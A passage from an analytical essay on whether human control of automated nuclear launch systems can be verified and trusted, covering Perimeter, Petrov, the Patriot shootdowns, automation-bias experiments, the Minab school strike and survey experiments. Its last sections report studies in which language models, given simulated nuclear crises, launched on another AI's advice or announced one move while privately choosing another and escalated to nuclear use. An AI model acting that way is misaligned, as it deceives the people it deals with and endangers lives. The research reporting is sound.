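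Fear of sabotage probably also explains some of the Soviet secrecy about Perimeter. Thompson compares Perimeter with the American command aircraft that stayed in the air around the clock so that someone could respond if Washington were destroyed. The United States told the Soviets about those flights to deter them. An enemy has trouble finding an aircraft in flight even if it knows the aircraft exists. Perimeter depended on a fixed bunker, sensors and a link to the General Staff, all of which an enemy could study.

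Moscow could have announced Perimeter without revealing the bunker's location, but a full and honest description would still have been awkward. It would have disclosed that the system was normally off, which would have given an attacker a reason to strike when there was no crisis. It would probably also have mentioned the officers in the bunker, and the Americans could then have questioned their willingness to launch. Leaving out these facts would have made the announcement partly a bluff.

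Washington might not have believed an announcement anyway. Some former American officials, including George Shultz, who was secretary of state when the system went into service, thought the idea was a fantasy until Thompson showed them evidence. Moscow could have supported an announcement by telling Washington beforehand what to look for in the test of November 1984. But observers still could not have told from the test whether a machine or an officer had given the launch order.

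The outside world learned about Perimeter mostly from people who had worked on it. Yarynich cautiously shared details with Blair in the early 1990s and published a book in 2003 through Blair's organization rather than in Moscow. Several insiders have now spoken on the record, but they still disagree about whether the fully automatic trigger ever entered service. An American president in 1985 would have had far less evidence on that question.

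### What a rival can look at

A state that wants to prove a person is in control has to show that no route to a launch bypasses that person, and one that wants to prove nobody is in control has to show that no one has kept a hidden way to stop the machine. Both are hard to prove because they require evidence that something is absent, and most of the evidence a state can offer shows only what its rules are.

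| Evidence | If the state says a person can intervene | If the state says nobody can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Shows that someone could stop this weapon on that day | Weak, since a hidden operator may be at work |
| Public statement | Shows only the rule | Shows only the leader's word |
| Private message | Shows only the rule, perhaps in more detail | Shows only the leader's word |
| Intelligence | May show people actually stepping in | May reveal a secret override, or fail to find one |
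| Published procedures | Show the rule and perhaps how crews train | Show the rule, which may omit an override |
| Inspection | Can show that a person can intervene at the sites visited | Weak, since an override may be somewhere else |
| Shared code | Shows an approval step, if the weapons run that code | Shows no stop command, though someone might cut the power |

Public statements are the easiest evidence to produce. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who announces an active automated system puts their reputation at stake, and that a government caught bluffing will have more trouble getting its later claims believed. But a rival can catch this bluff only through a leak, or by crossing the line and finding that no automated response follows. Even then, the leader's own voters might well be relieved to learn that the system did not exist, so the audience costs that make other public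 threats believable are probably small here. A private message is even easier to falsify. But it can include details that no government would publish, and the rival may be able to check some of them.

Intelligence is the only evidence that the state does not choose to present, although it can plant false leads. If a rival intercepted an exercise in which officers held up a launch order because they doubted the warning, it would learn more about human control than from any official document. Published procedures are somewhat better evidence if many people have worked under them. Former missile officers can describe how American crews vote on a launch, and a government would find it hard to invent thousands of such careers. But their accounts concern drills, so a rival must still guess what crews would do in a war.

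Arms inspectors have traditionally counted missiles, which are large and take time to move. Human control depends on wiring, software and training, and an inspector can directly see only the wiring. If no cable or radio link connects the warning computers to the launchers, a person has to carry the decision between them. An inspector can confirm on the day of the visit that no such link exists.

Sharing the code seems more thorough, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to do it, because an enemy might find a weakness. Inspectors would also need to know that the weapons were running the program they had read. Lonergan adds that even the engineers who build today's AI models struggle to trace how a model reached a particular output. This matters less for verifying human control than it might seem, because an approval step can be a simple switch or a few lines of ordinary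 code, which inspectors could understand even if they couldn't understand the software that detects attacks. They would then know that a person must approve, but not whether that person can independently judge what the software reports.

### Making human control checkable

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) mainly calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One obstacle is that governments do not agree on what human control means. Lonergan reports that the United States and China have struggled to reach a shared understanding of it for AI-enabled weapons. If one side considers it enough that a commander switched the system on last week, and the other requires someone to approve each strike, each can meet its own definition of human control.

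Of the safeguards proposed this year, Daryl Kimball's firebreaks seem the easiest to check, because an inspector can look for a physical connection. Patell and Guest, who write about restraint with very powerful AI, propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. A rival could read such a document but would still have to trust that the military's version of the system followed it.

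Schwartz and Horowitz want nuclear-armed states to sign a legally binding agreement that prohibits automated launch, and to write the ban into their domestic law. They admit that verifying compliance would be extremely challenging, if not impossible, but argue for the agreement because a formal public commitment gives states more to lose by cheating. A domestic law may add a check that a treaty does not, since officers ordered to automate launch could refuse the order as illegal or report it. This would help most in countries where officers can safely do either.

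Imperfect verification can still be useful. Patell and Guest note that a rival deciding whether to start a preventive war may need only somewhat more confidence that it is safe, and only until its own position improves. A rival that sees a physical gap between the warning computers and the launchers would at least know it had some time before anyone could automate the system.

A rival would find it harder to verify that the person's veto is effective. Two governments could let each other watch exercises in which somebody feeds a false alarm into the warning system and the officers have to catch it. No nuclear-armed state seems likely to agree to this soon. Yarynich hoped that the United States and Russia would one day share the secrets of their command systems. But according to West Hawaii Today, the two governments argued for a decade over a joint center for early-warning data and never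 set it up.

Openness also creates a military risk, because any evidence that convinces a rival that one particular person must approve every launch also reveals whom to kill and which links to jam. Under a fail-safe rule, that knowledge makes a first strike more attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen the forces they would use to retaliate after an attack, mainly so that fewer states feel a need to automate. Stronger forces would also make openness safer, as long as a successor could still reach them after the first veto holder was dead.

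## Whether the person will overrule the machine

Inspectors could confirm that a person must approve every launch without learning what that person would do when a warning came in. The conditionality formula describes this behavior with v1, the chance that the person cancels a genuine order, and v0, the chance that they cancel a mistaken one. The worked examples so far used invented values for both. Real values are hard to find because few false alarms have been serious enough to test anyone, and most experiment participants have never been in charge of a weapon.

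### Trusting too much, trusting too little and running out of time

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than it deserves. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person does nothing about a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output in favor of one's own judgment, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. The paper's example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and fired.

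The *Vincennes* crew could start an attack as well as stop one, so they could make a mistake that a person with only a veto cannot. A veto holder who distrusts the machine cancels too many orders, which raises both v1 and v0, while automation bias lowers both.

Lack of time is a separate problem. An officer may doubt a warning but have no time to check it, and the result then depends on what the system does when nobody answers. The table pairs the error-prone system from earlier with five reviewers whose habits are invented. That system orders a strike 90 percent of the time after a provocation and 30 percent of the time without one. The last two reviewers are careful but run out of time on half of all orders.

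| Reviewer | Cancels genuine orders (v1) | Cancels mistaken orders (v0) | Chance of an undeserved strike | Conditionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.780 |
| Has automation bias | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.612 |
| Distrusts the machine | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.345 |
| Short of time, system needs approval | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.390 |
| Short of time, system fires unless stopped | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.165 | 0.690 |

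The rival in that example is deterred only if conditionality reaches 0.70, and only the careful reviewer with enough time achieves that. The reviewer with automation bias leaves conditionality almost where it would be without a reviewer, at 0.60. The distrustful reviewer stops nearly all the mistaken strikes but also most of the deserved ones. Lack of time has a similar effect to distrust if the system needs approval, because unanswered orders lapse, and a similar effect to automation bias if the system fires unless somebody objects. Better training might cure automation bias, but it would do little to help an officer who has only ten seconds to decide.

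A reviewer who accepts every order holds only a nominal veto. Accepting every order can restore a threat that a reluctant officer had weakened. In the earlier example of an accurate system and a reluctant officer, conditionality was 0.59. If the officer starts accepting everything, conditionality returns to 0.97, but the chance of an undeserved strike also returns to 2 percent, ten times what it was when the officer was reluctant. A pledge of human control then offers no protection to a rival worried about machine errors, since the person would not catch any.

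The threat becomes credible again only if the rival knows that the officer accepts everything the machine recommends. A rival that still thinks the officer is reluctant attacks anyway, and the machine retaliates.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command center near Moscow for Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a howling siren, a screen flashing "launch" and an alert at the system's highest confidence level. Petrov's instructions were to report the attack immediately, but he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

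Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two of his reasons. He thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. Ground radar had not detected any missiles, but it could not see beyond the horizon, so this was weak evidence in the first minutes. An investigation later found that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

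Some invented numbers show how much the first reason could matter. Suppose the satellites never miss a real attack and raise a false alarm one night in a thousand. An officer who thinks the chance of an attack tonight is 1 in 100,000 should conclude that only about 1 percent of alarms are real. In a severe crisis, the officer might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and then half of all alarms would be real. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 real attacks would open with five missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show that few. Taking the number of missiles into account lowers the chance that the alarm is real from 50 percent to about 2 percent. The computer could not have made this adjustment, because it depended on what Petrov knew about American strategy.

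Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had confirmed the warning, it would have gone up the chain of command to leaders with only minutes to decide. The Irregular Warfare Center thinks retaliation would have been almost certain. That is probably too strong, because the radar that normally confirmed satellite warnings would have detected nothing, giving a leader who waited good reason to doubt the satellites. But leaders could not be relied on to wait that month. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, killing all 269 people aboard, and Bruce Blair thought the whole Soviet system was then geared to expect an attack and answer it very quickly.

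Petrov may not have held a veto. If the satellite warning had already gone out automatically, as Ryabikhin's account implies, he was only giving advice, which his superiors were free to ignore. They accepted it. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the duty officer who took his call passed the words "false alarm" up the chain without asking for an explanation. That officer deferred to Petrov about as readily as someone with automation bias defers to a computer, and was lucky that Petrov was right.

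Petrov's rule of thumb, that a real attack would be massive, would have failed against some real attacks. A strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have needed only a few missiles, and he could have dismissed it as a malfunction. Hundreds of missiles on the screen would presumably have convinced him. In terms of the formula, he had a high v0 and, for small attacks only, a high v1. Having him on duty therefore did little to weaken the Soviet threat to answer an all-out attack, but it weakened any threat to answer a small one rather more.

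Chatham House reports that Petrov afterwards received an official reprimand for not following protocol. Petrov said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to write up the incident in the log. He thought a reward was impossible because it would have meant punishing the influential scientists who had built the system. On either account, an officer who heard the story would have learned that being right about a false alarm could still lead to a reprimand.

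### The Patriot battery in Kuwait

An American air defense crew faced a similar choice in the early hours of March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and accepted the machine's identification. Their Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when it tracked a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent a coded signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and received no reply. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

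The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have looked very dangerous. Unlike Petrov, they thought they could not risk being wrong for a few minutes.

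The board found many causes besides the crew's decision. The criteria in the Patriot computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so an aircraft descending to land could also meet them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

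The crew responsible for the shootdown were doing what the army had taught them. The board reported that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service 2004). Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of trust from automation bias, arguing that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in senior leaders' decisions and not in an individual's psychology. They make a similar argument about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets in Gaza. They write that early reports of officers having only seconds to approve each strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how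 much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. A rival could learn about this kind of trust from a training manual more easily than it could find out how a particular officer thinks.

The army's instruction made sense for a war with many incoming missiles, but Iraq fired few. A Pentagon task force, quoted by MIT Technology Review, said the largely automatic protocol was one "that would be needed for heavy missile attacks". In such an attack most tracks are real missiles, and a crew that hesitates will miss some. The Patriots shot down eight Iraqi missiles, possibly nine, and also hit two allied aircraft, so roughly one in five or six of their hits was on their own side.

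The second aircraft was a U.S. Navy F/A-18 shot down in April 2003, killing its pilot. According to a *Washington Post* story in the AI Incident Database, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. The three groups had similar training and were following the same track, so they were hardly independent checks.

### Experiments with airplanes and nuclear crises

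*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants learned three identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and practiced on five aircraft. They then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After each answer, they saw a teammate's recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. In a control condition, the teammate could not be reached and the first answer stood.

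People were especially likely to change their answers when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Those who knew the least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's knowledge questions correctly, so this pattern is probably weak evidence about experts.

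The thesis experiment that Tao describes in *AI-nuclear integration* put 113 people in something closer to Petrov's situation. They saw five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what had happened. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but an "AI" put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

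| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error in the first four | 9.1% |

The AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could read themselves, so its warning added no new facts. The effect is large but rests on few people. With 113 participants in three groups, it probably reflects about eleven launches in one group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao also points out that no group had a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colonel. In a real crisis, the stakes could make officers more careful, but stress and years in which the system had never been wrong could make them less careful. Tao does not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

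In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, including the half or so of trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2 percent for the comparison group and 8.3 percent for cadets, according to the study's statistical model.

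Kahn and colleagues credit this partly to the cadets' education, though they say they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups might matter too. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task. In untimed practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model still finds a gap between the groups after controlling for practice scores, which is some reassurance that skill alone does not explain it.

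The findings on distrust are weaker. Both groups kept their own answer after right advice in about 45 percent of all trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But they counted every unchanged answer as a rejection. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, about the number expected if 236 people each played five easier rounds and had an AI adviser in 44 percent of them. The count therefore probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer can look like distrust, so the experiment gives a rough idea of v0 but not much of v1.

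The design may also make people look better at reviewing a machine's orders than they would be in practice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a launch officer usually sees the machine's conclusion first and has less room to form an independent opinion. The experiment could not detect errors of omission either, because participants had no chance to correct a mistake that the adviser had failed to mention.

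### The school in Minab

Errors of omission may have mattered most in the worst recent case. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Torpey relays a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The Pentagon had not released that review by late November, so the account of how the school became a target is secondhand.

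American databases had listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for years. Satellite images suggest that walls separated the school from the neighboring base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows playground markings and a soccer pitch. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Officials entered the site into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps choose targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though officials told Bloomberg it was not clear why.

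Those officials describe overreliance on Maven as one failure among several. Palantir's spokesperson rejected the blame, saying that the company is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also attributes the basic problem to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said more generally that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

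David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, but a person can make the final decision on a target and still rely on the machine to detect that it is a school. If the officials' account is accurate, catching the mistake did not require anyone to overrule Maven. Someone only had to check the target, but the lack of a warning from the system seems to have been taken as a sign that there was nothing to find.

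Checking this one target would have been easy, because the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. But American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any such team reviewed the site until the missiles were in the air. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take one person about a week without sleep, while ten people could split the work and finish in under 17 hours. They could presumably have done most of it before the war began.

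Responsibility remains disputed. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school, and Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Deaths can rise without each recommendation getting worse, because a faster system also lets a military strike more often. But the credibility of threats depends on the number of mistakes as well as the rate. People who can be bombed because of an old database entry have less reason to think their behavior will keep them safe.

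### What makes people check

Of the remedies in these experiments, seeing the machine fail had the clearest effect. One obvious error in training cut launches in Tao's test from 31.4 percent to 9.1 percent, about the same as for people with no AI. Participants had seen the AI succeed or fail only four times, so nobody knows how long the lesson would last in an officer who then watched the system work perfectly for five years. It might wear off, since a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

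Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It was sensible given what they had been told, but the "well tested" advisers in the experiment were wrong as often as the others. Officers in a real command center who trusted a certificate would depend on whoever had issued it.

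Explanations from the machine can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues do not say by how much. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs push people to engage critically and to verify the output independently.

The case for independent information comes mainly from the incidents. Petrov's view of American strategy did not depend on the satellites. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. The Tornado incident also provides the best evidence for a forced delay, since the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft within moments, when it turned. Neither observation is quantified, and if the track had been a real missile, a delay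 of thirty seconds might have killed the crew.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Torpey reports that Palantir's new checks have already caught some anomalies. This could work well for stale records, which are tedious for people to find, but a second program may defer to the first as people do. Tao gave the same nuclear crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without the AI's advice. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are now very old, and current ones may behave differently. Tao's recommendation to run the systems in parallel, without letting one see another's output, still seems sound.

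People's trust in a system also changes as they get used to it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects new military technologies to go through an early period of hype, when people trust them too much and stop looking for errors. Later there can be a "trust gap", when the technology has become better than its reputation. In the first period, a future Petrov might leave the judgment to the machine. This is a particular risk with nuclear warning systems, which have to be trained on simulated data because there are no real attacks to learn from. In the second period, officers might reject genuine warnings from a system that has become very reliable, and a rival who knew this would take the threat less seriously.

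A remedy's effect on the credibility of a threat depends on how it changes officers' responses to both mistaken and genuine orders. Tao's final crisis was always a false alarm, so the experiment shows only that people who had seen the AI fail were better at ignoring a bad warning. They may also have become more likely to ignore a good one. Suppose that officers reviewing the error-prone system behaved like Tao's participants and that the training lowered their acceptance of mistaken orders from 31.4 to 9.1 percent. The chance of an undeserved strike would fall by almost 7 percentage points. But if the training also raised the share of genuine orders they cancelled by more than about 7 percentage points, the threat would become weaker overall. With the accurate system, which makes few mistakes, an increase of half a percentage point would be enough to weaken it.

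## Experiments on automated threats and simulated crises

An officer's willingness to cancel a launch order affects a threat only if the rival has some idea of it. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied the rival's side directly. They gave British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) a description of a Russian nuclear threat, and compared reactions when President Putin controlled the launch with reactions when a computer did.

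### A nuclear threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

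In the human-controlled version, respondents read that Putin would make the final decision and that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military. In the automated version, they read that Russia's AI systems would launch by themselves if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. They also read that a computer would make the final decision and that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

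Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch if NATO stayed behind it. They also rated their support for British missiles or aircraft joining a NATO operation. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times, with some changes. The MPs' percentages come from an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*.

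| | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Sentence on who makes the final decision | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
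| Effect on support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of an accident if NATO holds back | Up over 13 points | Up | No clear change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

In September 2023, 20 percent of citizens strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin did. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

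Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to work against Russia as well, by making the British see Russia as more dangerous and want to spend more on defence. They found no significant difference on either measure, probably because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed the answers close to the top of the scale.

### Danger on both sides of the line

By Myerson's measure, automation did not strengthen the threat in September 2023. It added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line, but slightly more to the perceived chance of an accident if NATO held back. Conditionality, the difference between these two chances, therefore did not grow.

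The MPs saw a 38.5 percent chance of a strike if NATO crossed Putin's line and a 26.3 percent chance of an accident if it did not, a difference of about 12 points. With the automated system, the difference was about 11 points. Both differences are upper limits on how much holding back would reduce the risk, since some MPs presumably thought Russia might attack deliberately even then. By these estimates, most of the danger would remain if NATO held back.

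If respondents had followed the formula, automation should not have made them more inclined to hold back. Perhaps they reacted to the total danger without considering how much of it they could avoid. They may also have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, so holding back would shorten the time in which an accident could happen. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help a coercer, and this assumption would explain how.

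The survey also suggests that belief in the threat was only part of why automation made people more willing to give way. In the 2025 version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that credibility accounts for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on citizens. Such estimates depend on strong assumptions about what else might influence both perceived credibility and willingness to give way. But this one fits the behavior of the MPs, who gave way more often to the automated threat even though they considered it no more likely to be carried out.

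### Testing the inference

The automated version differs from the human-controlled one in more than the absence of a veto. In it, Putin has taken an extra, very risky step, which might convince people that he cares more about Estonia than they thought. The launch also has a more specific trigger, and the words "artificial intelligence" probably remind respondents of films. Any of these differences could have raised the estimates by 12.3 points even if respondents believed Putin could still stop the launch.

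A real government would find it hard to prove that its system existed, so its claim would probably have a smaller effect than the survey found. If people who are unsure take an average of the two threats, weighted by how likely they think the system is to exist, someone who thinks it 50 percent likely would raise their estimate by about 6 points, and someone who thinks it 25 percent likely by about 3.

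The change of wording comes closest to a test of the veto. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about the computer's final decision because a real system might well include an override. They expected this to shrink the effect of automation, but citizens in February 2024 still found the automated threat more credible. In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the increase in credibility among the public at over 13 points, apparently from this second survey. If so, telling people outright that no human could intervene added little. But nobody asked respondents whether they thought Putin could still stop the launch, so they may have assumed that he could not.

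The fall in support for crossing the line was not statistically significant in February, but the effect may not have shrunk, because a somewhat smaller or noisier result can miss the threshold by chance. The two surveys also used different people five months apart, so a proper comparison would need to randomly assign the two wordings within one survey.

Every respondent first read a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO off and mentioned only that Russian radar and satellites could detect an attack. In September, 54 percent of citizens supported using missiles and aircraft after reading it. Support fell to about 47 percent when Putin made an explicit nuclear threat and kept control, and to 42 percent when he automated it. Making the threat explicit therefore reduced support at least as much as automating it did. Automation seems to have had a larger effect among MPs. Their support was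 13.3 points lower after the automated threat than after the vague one, and about nine points lower than after the human-controlled one.

The MPs answered the same questions three times, and anyone who reads two nearly identical threats in a row will notice what changed. Schwartz and Horowitz defend the design by citing research in which participants rarely adjusted their answers to please the researchers, and they add that a wish to be consistent would hide differences. But a real parliament would face one threat, with no human-controlled version to compare it with. The sample is also small, so nine percentage points is ten or eleven of the 117 MPs.

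Answering a survey is also much easier than deciding in a crisis. A respondent loses nothing by being brave or cautious. A prime minister would have allies to consult, private channels to Moscow and Britain's own nuclear weapons, and might face a public that had watched Estonian towns burn for a week. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that public opinion matters anyway, because leaders find it easier to give way when voters would accept it. They also cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which politicians and other elites nearly always reacted in the same direction as the public. On credibility, however, the MPs did not react as the public had.

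### Why MPs gave way to a threat they found no more credible

In the automated version, a NATO attack would automatically trigger a launch, but on average MPs thought a launch only 39 percent likely. They may have expected the machine to fail, or Putin to switch it off as soon as the first aircraft took off. A burned bridge is supposed to make the outcome certain, but these politicians treated even a confirmed doomsday machine more like Schelling's die.

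Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why the MPs nevertheless backed away from the automated threat. One is that they were less sure of their estimates for the computer, which is an unfamiliar technology and cannot be reasoned with. Suppose an MP thinks Putin has a 39 percent chance of launching, while the machine's chance is equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent. The average is 39 percent in both cases. An MP who cared only about the average would treat the threats alike, but one who disliked unknown odds would be more careful with the machine.

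Schwartz and Horowitz compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. If MPs had seen nuclear war as an infinite loss, though, a 38.5 percent chance of it would have been enough to make every one of them hold back under the human-controlled threat. Yet the average MP leaned towards crossing the line in both versions. The MPs' answers fit better with a dislike of unknown odds and a very large but finite loss.

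The other explanation is that MPs wanted an excuse. Giving way to a nuclear threat is humiliating, and it would be easier to explain to voters if Russia had done something unprecedented. An automated threat would then work by reducing the political damage of conceding, so it would have to be public, and it would probably lose its effect as such threats became familiar.

The effect of a human veto depends on which explanation is right. If MPs fear the machine because they cannot reason with it, telling them that a Russian general could stop it might make them bolder, even if their estimate of the odds stayed at 39 percent. If they mainly want an excuse, the general would matter only to the extent that he made the threat look ordinary. Schwartz and Horowitz tested neither explanation. A survey could test both by asking MPs for a range as well as a single estimate, and by telling some of them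 that Putin had made the threat in private.

Even if the effect is real, it may be too small to tempt many governments. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents did not change their views. A leader would have to accept the danger of a machine that can start a nuclear war for a shift of about nine points, and Reiter's evidence suggests that leaders dislike giving up such control even for larger gains.

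### AI models in command

In a study published in February 2026, Payne, of King's College London, had AI models command nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz had asked people about a hypothetical machine. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional powers, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

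Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. The side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any nuclear action, even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only the model that took the action was told that the escalation was accidental.

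Payne measured credibility by having each model rate, every turn, whether its opponent's recent actions matched its announcements and whether the opponent followed through on its stated aims. On the first question, opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 highly credible about half the time and Gemini about a fifth of the time. These ratings roughly followed the models' records. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on more than 70 percent of turns, and Gemini did so on half.

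This score doesn't quite measure credibility, meaning how likely a player is to carry out a threat. A player that always promises restraint and keeps its promise scores well, although nobody has reason to fear it. GPT-5.2 played this way in the games without a deadline and lost all four of those games against the other models.

Payne concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. The evidence comes from the games in which each model played itself.

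| Players | Mutual credibility | First nuclear move | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
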